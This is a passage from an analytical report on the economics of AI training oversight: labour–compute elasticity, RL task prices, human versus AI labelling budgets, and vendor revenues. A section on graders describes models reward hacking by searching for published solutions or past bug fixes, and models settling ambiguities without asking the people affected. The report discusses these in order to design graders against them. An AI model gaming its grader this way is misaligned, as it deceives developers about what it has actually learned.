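An elasticity cannot be negative in this theory, but the main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A fourfold rise in the relative price of labour would cut labour per unit of compute to about 1/36 of its previous level if the elasticity were 2.58, but would not change it if the elasticity were zero.

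The results conflict because they depend on whether one uses the price of compute or the price of a large experiment. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, which looks like easy substitution of compute for labour. But leading models grew so quickly that an experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to wages. Labour's share of spending still fell, as one would expect if labour and compute were complements.

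Neither result is reliable enough to settle the question. The first depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but one gives an estimate of 0.89. Unlike 2.58, this estimate is below 1, though it is not clearly different from 1.

The second has a more basic problem. For lack of data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its R&D compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs in 2024. An error in the assumed ratio would affect the slope only if the true ratio changed over time.

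It is also hard to tell how much of a change in oversight was caused by the change in price. For the invented developer in the first section, the hourly price ratio rose fourfold and the hours of human work per GPU-hour fell by a factor of 13, which gives an elasticity of about 1.9 under the formula. But the developer might have expanded its use of compute because larger models worked better, and might have done so even at the old prices. The true elasticity could then be much lower. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that companies' growing use of training compute accounts for much of the variation in their data.

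Their estimate would not measure oversight even if it were precise. Their labour figure is each company's total headcount, including operations and product staff, while outside contractors do much of the judging of answers. Their compute figure represents experiments, not AI judges. They were also studying the discovery of better algorithms, which may need a different mix of people and machines from teaching a model good behaviour. And they assumed that AI did no research before 2025, so they could not use their data to estimate how easily it replaces people.

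Other researchers have mostly assumed an elasticity or borrowed one. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) set the elasticity between scientists and compute at 1, then tested other values. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes an elasticity below 1 between research tasks. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knows of no good estimate for AI research and looks to other parts of the economy instead. The economists Oberfield and Raval, for example, estimate an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 between ordinary capital and labour in the United States. But *AI and jobs* warns that an economy-wide elasticity may reveal little about how individual companies replace labour with AI.

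Better evidence would have to come from developers. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings "inconclusive" and suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A developer could ask the same questions about oversight, but doubling may be too small a change to be informative. If people and machines each accounted for half the budget, doubling the human work alone would raise the result by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2, and few managers could tell the difference. The gap would be wider for a tenfold increase, which would raise the result by 82% at the lower elasticity and 333% at the higher one.

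## Why pay thousands of dollars for one training task?

A developer that trains a model on an RL task pays for human work once, to design the problem and its grader, and for compute every time the model attempts it. Buyers and sellers interviewed by Barber and Denain mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Paying that much can make sense, because the compute for the attempts may cost more than the task, and a faulty grader wastes that compute. How much more a better task is worth depends on how much it improves training, which no one appears to have measured.

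### Mechanize's calculation

The start-up Mechanize, which sells software-engineering tasks, made the case for expensive ones in August 2025. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, started from the $15 per million output tokens that xAI charged for its Grok 4 model. They expected attempts to average about 500,000 tokens within a year. They also assumed 64 attempts at each task per run, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model:

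500,000 tokens × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 attempts = $480 per run

Developers reuse tasks in experiments and in later models. With five uses, the compute for one task costs $2,400. Erdil and colleagues argued that a developer would gain little by paying only $100 for the task, because the saving would be small and the much larger compute spending would produce a worse result. They forecast that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. In mid-2025, attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens, or $480 of compute over five uses, so they thought it was already inefficient to pay much less than $500 per task.

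Mechanize has an obvious interest in this conclusion. It advertises salaries of $300,000 to $400,000 for software engineers, and a typical task takes one engineer about a week, according to its description of the job. That is $5,800 to $7,700 in salary per task, before equity, review and computing costs. To cover these costs, Mechanize needs to sell each task for thousands of dollars or sell the same task to several customers.

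### The sum at late-2026 prices

The price of the best models' tokens and the length of attempts have probably both risen since then. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens in September 2026. Erdil and colleagues used an estimate that transcripts grow fivefold a year. At that rate, the average attempt would reach about 850,000 tokens by December 2026. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives 1 million output tokens as a reasonable guess for tasks at the limit of a model's ability.

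| Assumptions | Tokens per attempt | Price per million | One run | Five uses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mid-2025 tasks | 100,000 | $15 | $96 | $480 |
| Mechanize's forecast | 500,000 | $15 | $480 | $2,400 |
| Late 2026, long task | 1 million | $50 | $3,200 | $16,000 |
| Same, at a third of list price | 1 million | $16.67 | $1,067 | $5,333 |
| Late 2026, short task at a third of list price | 100,000 | $16.67 | $107 | $533 |

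Using running cost instead of list price changes the answer a lot. Erdil and colleagues use list price because a developer could have sold the same computing capacity to customers. That is the right measure if the developer is turning customers away for lack of chips. If it has spare capacity, or would have to cut its prices to sell more, an attempt costs it only what it spends on running the model. That is less than the list price, which includes a profit margin. If running costs were a third of list price, which is only an assumption here, the $16,000 would fall to about $5,300.

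An estimate on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, is much lower than Mechanize's. It puts the compute for a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. Mechanize's 320 attempts fall within that range, so the difference comes from the cost of each attempt, which Mechanize puts at $7.50. A threefold markup in the list price and attempts a third as long would together explain a ninefold difference. Many RL tasks are much shorter than the hardest ones, and Olmo 3's attempts, for example, averaged a little over 10,000 tokens.

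A reader of the Redwood post objected that its estimate was 10 to 100 times too low, because they expected about 100 training steps with around 100 attempts in each, or 10,000 attempts in total. But the model would make that many attempts at one task only if it attempted the task at every step, and developers usually spread a run over many tasks.

The late-2026 figures could also be too low for some tasks because they leave out input, the text a model reads. METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, counting both input and output. If 15 million of those were input, they would cost $150 per attempt at $10 per million, three times as much as a million output tokens. The cost would be lower if the provider discounted text the model had already read.

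### How much better must an expensive task be?

Even if the compute for a task costs $2,400, the task itself may not be worth thousands of dollars. Suppose a developer with a fixed budget pays p for each task and c for the compute to train on it. Paying more for each task leaves it with fewer tasks. If spending 1% more on a task makes it e% more useful for training, and each task adds to the result independently of the others, the best price is

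p = c × e / (1 − e)

The table gives this price for three levels of compute: a tenth of Mechanize's figure, Mechanize's figure and the late-2026 figure for a long task.

| Gain from doubling the task's price | e | $240 of compute | $2,400 | $16,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 0.04 | $10 | $100 | $667 |
| 15% | 0.2 | $60 | $600 | $4,000 |
| 41% | 0.5 | $240 | $2,400 | $16,000 |

At $2,400 of compute, a $100 task is therefore the right purchase if a $200 task would be only 3% more useful. That could be true of a mathematics problem with a known answer, which needs little work to grade. It is much less likely for a long software task, where a cheap grader may reward the wrong thing altogether. With the same compute, a developer that pays $200 for a task is acting as if doubling the price would make it about 5% more useful. For a developer that pays $2,000, the figure is about 37%.

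The formula supports part of Mechanize's forecast. If e stays the same, the best price to pay for a task rises in proportion to the compute spent on it. Erdil and colleagues also point out that tasks generated in bulk by a program tend to be similar. The model then learns less from each additional task, which gives the developer another reason to buy fewer, better tasks.

### What developers have paid

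Barber and Denain's interviewees gave their prices by early 2026, several months before the August 2026 date in Mechanize's forecast. The top of their usual range was close to the forecast's "few thousand dollars", but the bottom was far below it. Some especially complex software tasks cost $20,000, though one founder called that rare. No later survey of task prices appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the typical price rose as forecast.

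| What the money pays for | Amount |
|---|---:|
| A freelancer's work on a hard Haskell task | $80–90 |
| One RL task, usual range | $200–2,000 |
| A Mechanize engineer's salary for a week | $5,800–7,700 |
| An unusually complex software task | $20,000 |
| A copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| A copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |

The freelance rate comes from *Freelance Haskell devs wanted*, an advertisement by the data vendor Parsewave on a forum for the programming language Haskell. Parsewave pays a freelancer $80 or $90 to design a problem that current models get wrong, write the solution and make sure the tests catch bad answers. It expects this to take about two hours on average, compared with about a week at Mechanize. Parsewave presumably charges AI developers more than it pays the freelancer.

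A website copy can support hundreds of tasks. If 200 tasks share a $20,000 copy, the copy adds $100 to the cost of each task. A $300,000 copy of Slack would add $1,500. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to develop ChatGPT Agent, which operates a browser for its users. At $20,000 each, 200 copies would have cost $4 million. OpenAI can reuse them for later models.

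However, it is unclear how often a developer can reuse a task or a copy. In *Don't build an RL environment startup*, the blogger andersonbcdefg argues that they lose nearly all their value once models have learned the skill they teach. If a task is useful for one run instead of five, Mechanize's compute figure falls by 80%, from $2,400 to $480, and the best price of the task falls by the same proportion.

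Part of the price may pay for exclusivity rather than quality. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. If a shared task costs $1,000 and an exclusive one costs $5,000, the extra $4,000 keeps the task from the developer's competitors, but the grader and the hours of human work are the same.

Developers also try to bring prices down. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic was buying from more than a dozen environment companies, probably to make them compete on price. They also believe that OpenAI was building its own human data team to avoid paying vendors' margins. Task prices could therefore fall because of lower vendor margins, with no change in the amount of human work.

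Reports of total spending vary widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks. But Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year and expects that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $90 million growing fivefold would be only $450 million. Wing VC is an investment firm, and neither its estimate nor the $1 billion figure is a disclosed expense.

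Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion with the roughly $19 billion OpenAI is projected to spend on R&D compute in 2026. It would be around 5% of that, although the two figures are for different companies. A task can cost as much as the compute used to attempt it and still be a small part of the total bill, which also covers pretraining and experiments. The supply of good tasks also limits how many a developer can buy. One founder's company could have earned more if it had been able to produce more tasks at the quality its customers required.

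### Graders, difficulty and quality control

Much of the human work goes into making the grader hard to cheat. A model training on a software task may search for a published solution or look in the project's history for the original bug fix. If the grader rewards this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, training reinforces it. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality.

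Small grading errors matter most on hard tasks. Suppose a model solves 2% of its attempts, and the grader wrongly passes 5% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, the grader passes 20 correct ones and 49 failures, so 71% of the attempts rewarded in training are failures. Cutting the error rate to 1% lowers that share to about a third.

A grader can also mark a model down unfairly. Mechanize describes one that checked for a parameter name that the model had no way to determine. Another task required the model to push its work to the main branch, the primary copy of the code. The model made its own copy of the project and pushed to the main branch there, so the grader found nothing and gave it zero. Mechanize's engineers read many transcripts of failed attempts to find out whether the model or the task caused the failure. They say writing the first version of a grader is usually easy, and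 most of the effort goes into repairing it.

Engineers usually combine two kinds of grading. Software tests give the same result each time, but the instructions must specify exactly what the tests check. A model grading with a rubric can accept different solutions, but may give the same work different scores. The rubric can also cover conduct that tests would miss. For example, Mechanize wants tasks that catch a model resolving an ambiguity itself when it should have asked the people affected. Deciding that this counts as a failure is oversight labour, whereas copying a website is ordinary software engineering.

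People also have to get the difficulty right. Common training methods compare attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if all of them pass or all of them fail. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 73% at a 2% pass rate, but only 6% at a 0.1% pass rate. In the other 94% of cases, the developer pays for 64 attempts that teach the model nothing. One interviewee suggested dropping a task when its pass rate reaches around 70%.

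A hard task is useful for training if the model can sometimes solve it. In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, seanzcai writes that a model can learn from a task it fails on a single try if it has a 30% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 tries, which is a pass rate of about 1.2% per try. A task with no success in 200 tries may be too hard to train on, or it may be impossible. To find out which, a vendor can pay a second person to solve it without seeing the answer.

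Even a well-chosen task yields little information for its cost. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a pass-or-fail grade gives the model at most one bit of information, and only when the model passes half the time. At a 2% pass rate, the average is about 0.14 bits per attempt. If each attempt uses a million tokens, a developer would pay $50 per grade at late-2026 list prices. Scores for partial success can provide more information, but someone has to decide what deserves partial credit.

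Vendors must also check the people who write the tasks. A researcher told Barber and Denain that it was hard to make sure contractors were not just using language models. Seanzcai, who offers to appraise vendors' data, describes companies in which operations staff check the contributors and engineers check the operations staff. Seanzcai also alleges that some vendors write an unrealistic test, sell data that improves models' scores on it, and make the test harder when models already do well. A developer without its own experts might pay more for a task that models pass less often but that is no better.

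### Tasks that models write

In programming, models can already produce tasks in bulk. Kourabi and Patel describe the pipeline behind SWE-rebench, a collection of tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub. It begins with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. A filter keeps those that resolved a well-described problem and included tests. A language model works out how to install each project. The pipeline then runs the tests and keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the original programmer's fix, every such test passes afterwards and nothing else breaks. Of the pull requests, 21,336, or fewer than 5%, became tasks.

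DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Grading these tasks still relies on human work, but programmers had already written the fixes and tests for their own projects, so DeepSeek didn't have to pay a vendor for them. Buying that many tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost about $5 million to $49 million.

Another method, SWE-smith, uses a model to insert bugs into working code and keeps those that break at least one existing test. Kourabi and Patel think leading developers probably combine the two approaches. Neither approach checks much beyond what the tests cover, though. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests even though some are much better engineered than others.

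Fields other than programming have less ready-made material for building a grader. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that people still wrote most rubrics, although a few companies were trying to have models write them. Models have improved a great deal since, so the share written by people may have changed. AI-built copies of software also had problems, and a researcher at an AI lab complained that many website copies were too buggy to be useful.

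Mechanize's engineers already write little code by hand. They direct AI agents that build the task, write the tests and analyse other agents' attempts, but a task still takes about a week. The company expects to automate more of the process, but it also expects tasks to become complex enough to need teams of engineers. The human cost per task could therefore rise even as each part of the work becomes cheaper.

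A model can write a useful training task by itself only if it usually fails the task but can grade attempts reliably. Planted bugs meet this condition because the pipeline has the original, working code. There is no similar reference answer for whether an agent should have consulted its user before making a decision, so a person still has to set the standard.

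## What happens when a fixed budget is split between people and machines?

In most published experiments, a fixed budget produced the best results when it was spent on a modest number of human judgements and a lot of machine work. Researchers who sent only selected comparisons to people matched or beat the results of full human labelling with 6% to 37% of the human labels. AI help can also make an hour of human review more productive, though in one large experiment it saved no time and pulled people's answers towards the model's. These experiments mostly used small models and ordinary tasks, and most treated human labels as correct.

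### More labels or a larger model

*Distill or Annotate?* (Kang, Xu and Ritter, 2023) compared two ways to build the best small model on a fixed budget. The first was to spend the whole budget on human labels and train a 60-million-parameter model directly on them. The second, distillation, was to buy some labels, train an 11-billion-parameter model on them, and then train the small model to imitate the large one on unlabelled text. Across six language tasks, labels cost 13 to 37 cents each, and a GPU-hour cost $1.88.

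Distillation was almost always the better use of the budget. The researchers started with 5,000 labels on FEVER, a task in which the model decides whether a factual claim is true. Spending another $101 on compute for distillation brought the small model to 74.2% accuracy. Without distillation, it needed 8,000 more labels, costing $1,032, to reach 74.0%. On two of the six tasks, a small model trained on every available label still did not match the distilled one. Distillation did worse mainly when the budget was very small. In one case, training the large model used $67.50 of the $100 available, which left little for training the small model to imitate it.

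The large model still had to learn each task from human labels. On FEVER, $100 of compute produced a small model with 74.3% accuracy when the large model had learned from 5,000 labels, and 71.6% when it had learned from 1,000.

### The same budget at half and twice the label price

Kang and colleagues priced a FEVER label at 12.9 cents. The table shows the best mix, recalculated from their main results, for labels at half and twice that price, with the price of compute unchanged.

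| Price of a label | Best mix for $500 | Best mix for $800 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.45 cents (half) | 5,000 labels, $150 of compute: 74.8% | 5,000 labels, $150 of compute: 74.8% |
| 12.9 cents (as assumed) | 1,000 labels, $150 of compute: 71.7% | 5,000 labels, $150 of compute: 74.8% |
| 25.8 cents (double) | 1,000 labels, $150 of compute: 71.7% | 1,000 labels, $150 of compute: 71.7% |

The best mix includes distillation at every price, and the price of labels affects only how many to buy. With a $500 budget, halving the price raises the best number of labels from 1,000 to 5,000, and with $800, doubling the price lowers it from 5,000 to 1,000. The jumps are large because the main results include distillation from only 1,000 or 5,000 labels. Most of these mixes leave money unspent, so a developer could probably do better with a number in between.

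Distillation is the better use of the budget unless labels become much cheaper. On the four tasks where labels alone could catch up with it, their price would have to fall by 61% on one task and by 90% to 96% on the other three.

### Buying AI labels in bulk

A developer can also have a model write the labels. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 2026) trained small classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They bought 3,800 human training labels for $316, or 8.3 cents each, and had GPT-5.2 label nearly 26,000 comments for $28. The classifiers trained on the larger set of AI labels did considerably better on a human-labelled test set than those trained on the human labels.

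The price gap is probably smaller than those figures imply. The 8.3 cents is the total bill divided by the number of comments, but some comments went to three or six people. Dividing by the roughly 8,150 individual judgements gives about 5 cents each. At that price, the human training labels cost about $194, seven times as much as the AI labels rather than eleven.

GPT-5.2 had an advantage only when the researchers asked it the same two questions as the human labellers: whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed them negatively. The advantage disappeared when they asked it a single overall question instead. More than half of the human judgements the researchers paid for went into the test set they used to find this.

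### Sending the hard cases to people

A developer can send each case to a person or a model, depending on which suits it better. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes one way to do this. The researchers collected both human and GPT-4 preferences for more than 10,000 pairs of answers. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the two and fitted a formula that predicts a reward model's score on a standard benchmark from the kinds of cases that went to people. They then used the formula to pick the most promising mixture.

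The best mixture used human labels for about 37% of the pairs and beat a dataset labelled entirely by people. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need human labels and that the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for the model. Building the formula required both human and model labels for the whole dataset, so the savings begin only with the next dataset.

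In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) needed even fewer human labels. GPT-4o first labels every pair. The researchers train a reward model on those labels and rank the pairs by how strongly the model's scores support each label. If the scores contradict a label the model was trained on, the label is probably wrong. The researchers automatically reverse the labels at the very bottom of the ranking and ask people to label the next group up. They then train a new reward model on the human labels and the more trustworthy AI ones, counting each human label several times, and repeat the process.

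On a dataset of chat comparisons, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised the reward model's accuracy from 75% to 90%. On summaries of online posts, human labels for 7% raised it from 79% to 88%. Accuracy means agreement with the human labels already in each dataset. Repeating the process without human labels brought almost no improvement.

The researchers also trained language models on the corrected labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with those of a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning:

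| Labels used in training | Win rate, chat | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with 6–7% human labels chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, with 6–7% human labels on likely errors | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On chat, targeted human labels added 8.9 points to the AI-only result, nearly three times the 3.3 points added by the same number of randomly chosen human labels. Targeted labelling even beat full human labelling. Xu and colleagues attribute this to leaving out noisy labels.

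Neither project's results are in dollars, but the prices from Lee and colleagues, 6 cents for an AI label and 67 cents for a human one, allow a rough estimate of the savings. The Allen Institute's mixture would cost 57% less than full human labelling, and the RLTHF labels 85% less, not counting the cost of training the extra reward models. These figures hold only if a hard case costs no more to label than an easy one. If a person needs three times as long for each selected case as for the others, and the average human label still costs 67 cents, the savings fall to 31% and 75%.

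A simpler approach is to use human judgments only where the AI judge is least confident. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI rater searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the people were right 71.3% of the time. Using the human votes only for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

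The improvement is small for the work involved. Each sentence received about 5.5 human ratings, and raters completed about 25 an hour, so the 280 sentences took roughly 61 hours. At $16 an hour, the ratings cost about $980 and added 30 correct judgements, or $32 each. Having people rate all 1,918 sentences would have cost around $6,700 and produced less accurate labels than the AI alone.

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their square-root rule to individual cases when the goal is to measure a model's average quality. The probability of consulting the better judge should be proportional to the square root of the cheap judge's expected squared error, up to 100% for the least certain cases. If that error is four times as large on medical questions as on travel questions, people should check twice as large a share of the medical questions.

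### Demonstrations or preferences

A developer also has to decide what kind of human work to buy. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) divided budgets of up to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and preference labels. They did more than 1,000 training runs on models with up to 8 billion parameters, covering summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. Since demonstrations are mostly material to imitate, the results bear on how much of a data budget should go to oversight.

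With budgets below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. As the budget grew, the best mix contained a larger share of preference labels, often three for every demonstration. Dropping demonstrations entirely hurt results, especially in mathematics, where the untrained model often answered without showing any steps. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations fixed this and improved results on analytical tests by 15% to 20%.

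The researchers then varied the price of a demonstration from ten times that of a preference label to a fifth of it. They estimated that a demonstration costs twice as much as a preference label when GPT-4o produces both ($0.0023 against $0.0011), and one to two times as much when people do. At most price ratios, it was better to buy some demonstrations first and then spend more on preference labels. Spending a larger share on demonstrations was better only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than preference labels.

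In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with models of up to 14 billion parameters, looking for every split that came close to the best result. With models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, splits covering 55% to 75% of the possible range achieved at least 90% of the best performance on most tasks. The range of near-best splits widened when demonstrations cost more. A split chosen with a small model usually also worked for a larger one.

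A 10% tolerance is generous, since it treats 72% accuracy as nearly as good as 80%. Raghavendra and colleagues found that 5,000 well-divided examples could match 20,000 badly divided ones, so the split can greatly affect cost. The two results are compatible because performance rises slowly as data grows, so a small loss in performance can represent a large waste of money. If many splits do perform about equally well, a developer can shift towards whichever kind of data is cheaper and lose little performance.

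*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, how to divide a budget between collecting correct answers and collecting human preferences over AI-generated answers. It proposes a method and proves that the resulting estimates are as precise as possible when the sample is large.

### Getting more from an hour of review

So far, people and models have judged separately. If a model helps a person to judge, the price of human judgement can fall even though the wage doesn't:

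effective hourly price = (hourly pay + cost of AI help per hour) × time with help / time without help

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) measured how an AI assistant affected people checking court cases against a list of legal requirements. In each case, the defendant had not responded to a claim. With the assistant, reviewers took 26% less time per requirement, about 37 seconds instead of 49, and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points to roughly 94%. If a reviewer earns $50 an hour and the assistant costs little to run, work that used to cost $50 now costs about $37 and is slightly more accurate.

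OpenAI tried something similar with CriticGPT, a model trained to find errors in ChatGPT's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports that contractors took about 50 minutes to write a critique of one answer. At $60 an hour, the median advertised rate for AI training work in coding, that would cost $50. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more thorough critiques than those working alone. Adding a contractor to CriticGPT did not make its critiques more thorough, but it reduced the number of imaginary bugs and trivial complaints.

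CriticGPT also found errors that people had missed in ChatGPT's training data. The researchers ran it on answers that one contractor had rated "flawless" and sent those it criticised to a second contractor, who agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had a serious problem. Without CriticGPT, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers as having a problem that serious. At these rates, a developer would need about 4 reviews to find each bad answer with CriticGPT, instead of 17 without it. Part of this gain came from choosing which answers to review again, not from faster or better reviewing.

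AI help can make each review more expensive and still be worthwhile. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking AI-generated video advertisements. Showing reviewers a list of possible faults raised the median review time from 2.9 to 4.1 minutes, which at $20 an hour raised the cost from about $1.00 to $1.40. The share of scenes in which they marked the product as wrong rose from 26% to 58%, so the cost per marked scene fell by about 37%.

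It is unclear how many of the extra marks were correct. If every unassisted mark was right, at least 63% of the assisted marks would have to be right for assisted review to cost less per real fault. On separate advertisements that people had labelled without seeing the AI's findings, only 46% of the AI's product warnings were correct. Reviewers can reject false warnings, but Agarwaal and colleagues could not tell how often reviewers accepted them out of misplaced trust. The AI's help may also have kept reviewers attentive. When working without it, one reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements but only 12% in the last 20, while that reviewer's rate held fairly steady when the AI's findings were visible.

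*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides stronger evidence of misplaced trust. In its pre-registered experiment with 410 people, AI suggestions did not make labellers any faster on subjective questions. The labellers felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the overall distribution of labels. Models tested against these labels appeared more accurate than they had before. A developer using AI suggestions this way would pay the full human price for labels that partly repeat the AI's suggestions.

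How much people rely on an AI depends on which parts of its output they see. In the Google DeepMind study, raters who saw the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation relied on it too much. They did better on the 280 difficult sentences when they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. If those ratings took as long as the unassisted ones, each additional correct judgement cost about $14 instead of $32. But the benefit disappeared as the raters gained experience, and the more leading kinds of help began to make their work worse, so savings that a developer measures in the first week may not last.

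### What the experiments leave out

Nearly all of the training experiments used models with 60 million to 14 billion parameters, on tasks such as chat, summaries and classification. At that size, compute costs almost nothing compared with human labels. Wang and colleagues estimate that training on one example costs $0.00002 to $0.0003, while a human label costs $0.50 to $1, so they leave compute out of the budget. But for a long RL task, the compute for the model's attempts can cost thousands of dollars. Nobody appears to have published a test of how to divide a budget between people and machines when compute is that expensive.

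Most of the experiments also use human labels as the standard, so they count an AI judge as wrong when it disagrees with a mistaken label. The mixes that performed best are therefore the cheapest ways to imitate human labellers on work that people can judge fairly well. They may be a poor guide for research proposals or long agent transcripts, where an ordinary labeller's opinion is a weak standard.

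The studies of assisted review measure the reviews, not the models that would learn from them. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would be to train one model with assisted reviewers and another with unassisted ones, then compare the two. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They also warn that an AI critic could introduce its own consistent errors into the labels.

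## What do accounts, filings and contracts show about what is bought?

Judging by public figures, leading AI developers appear to spend far more on compute than on data from people. OpenAI reportedly expected to spend about $1 billion on data in 2025 and more than $9 billion on training compute. One estimate for 2024 puts the cost of human data at three times that of compute, but it leaves out most of the compute that developers pay for. Spending on oversight labour is probably well below any of these data figures, because data budgets can also pay for demonstrations and simulated software.

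### Three times the cost of compute?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, added up the 2024 revenue of large data vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, and estimated the compute cost of leading models released that year, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The vendors' revenue was 3.1 times the compute cost. Barber and Denain, by contrast, put a leading developer's spending on RL tasks at around 5% of its spending on R&D compute.

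The two results conflict mainly because Zhu and Kang counted only the compute for final training runs. They state in footnotes that they excluded datacentre construction and the research that precedes a run. OpenAI's compute bill for 2024 gives an idea of how much that leaves out.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown to investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference (running models for customers). It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it put research compute at $2 billion and total R&D compute, including training, at $5 billion. The figures are approximate because the documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter.

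Final runs account for a small part of the $5 billion. For GPT-4.5, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The geometric middle of each range gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

GPT-4.5 came out in 2025, so it isn't among the models Zhu and Kang name. The OpenAI model they do name, GPT-4o, was much cheaper. Epoch estimates that its training took 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 operations. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour, the run cost between $14 million and $70 million, or roughly 0.3% to 1.4% of OpenAI's R&D compute for the year.

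The effect on the ratio is large. Scale and Surge's reported 2024 revenues, $870 million and $1.2 billion, add up to $2.07 billion. If these two vendors made up nearly all of Zhu and Kang's total, a ratio of 3.1 implies that the final runs cost about $670 million combined.

| Compute counted | Cost | Vendor revenue of $2.07 billion as a multiple |
|---|---:|---:|
| Final runs of leading 2024 models | about $0.67 billion | 3.1 |
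| OpenAI's R&D compute | $5 billion | 0.41 |
| OpenAI's R&D compute and inference | $6.8 billion | 0.30 |

The second and third rows compare the vendors' sales to all their customers with the compute of a single developer. Adding the compute of Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI would lower the ratio much further.

The cost of a final run is still the right figure for some purposes. A developer with a working recipe that wants another model of the same kind pays for little beyond the final run. But the cost of human data should then include only the data bought for that model. A vendor's annual revenue also covers data for experiments, abandoned projects and models released in other years. Zhu and Kang compared the total cost of human data with the marginal cost of compute, so their ratio does not support their conclusion that human data is the primary marginal cost of training.

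They also report that data-labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024 while compute costs grew 1.3-fold, and they attribute the first figure largely to Mercor's rise from $1 million to $100 million in annual revenue. But an increase of $99 million at one vendor is too small to explain most of an 88-fold rise in an industry total of more than $870 million. For the total to have grown that much, all the vendors together would have earned little more than $20 million in 2023, which is implausible because Scale was already supplying OpenAI's contractors in 2022. The 88 may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates, in which a tiny company that grows fast counts as much as a large one.

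### What the vendors earn

Estimates of a single vendor's revenue can differ by more than half. Bloomberg put Scale's 2024 revenue at about $870 million, which Zhu and Kang quote, while Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion. Adding Dataconomy's $1.2 billion for Surge to the higher estimate gives $2.6 billion, which equals 52% of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute. With Bloomberg's estimate, the total equals 41%.

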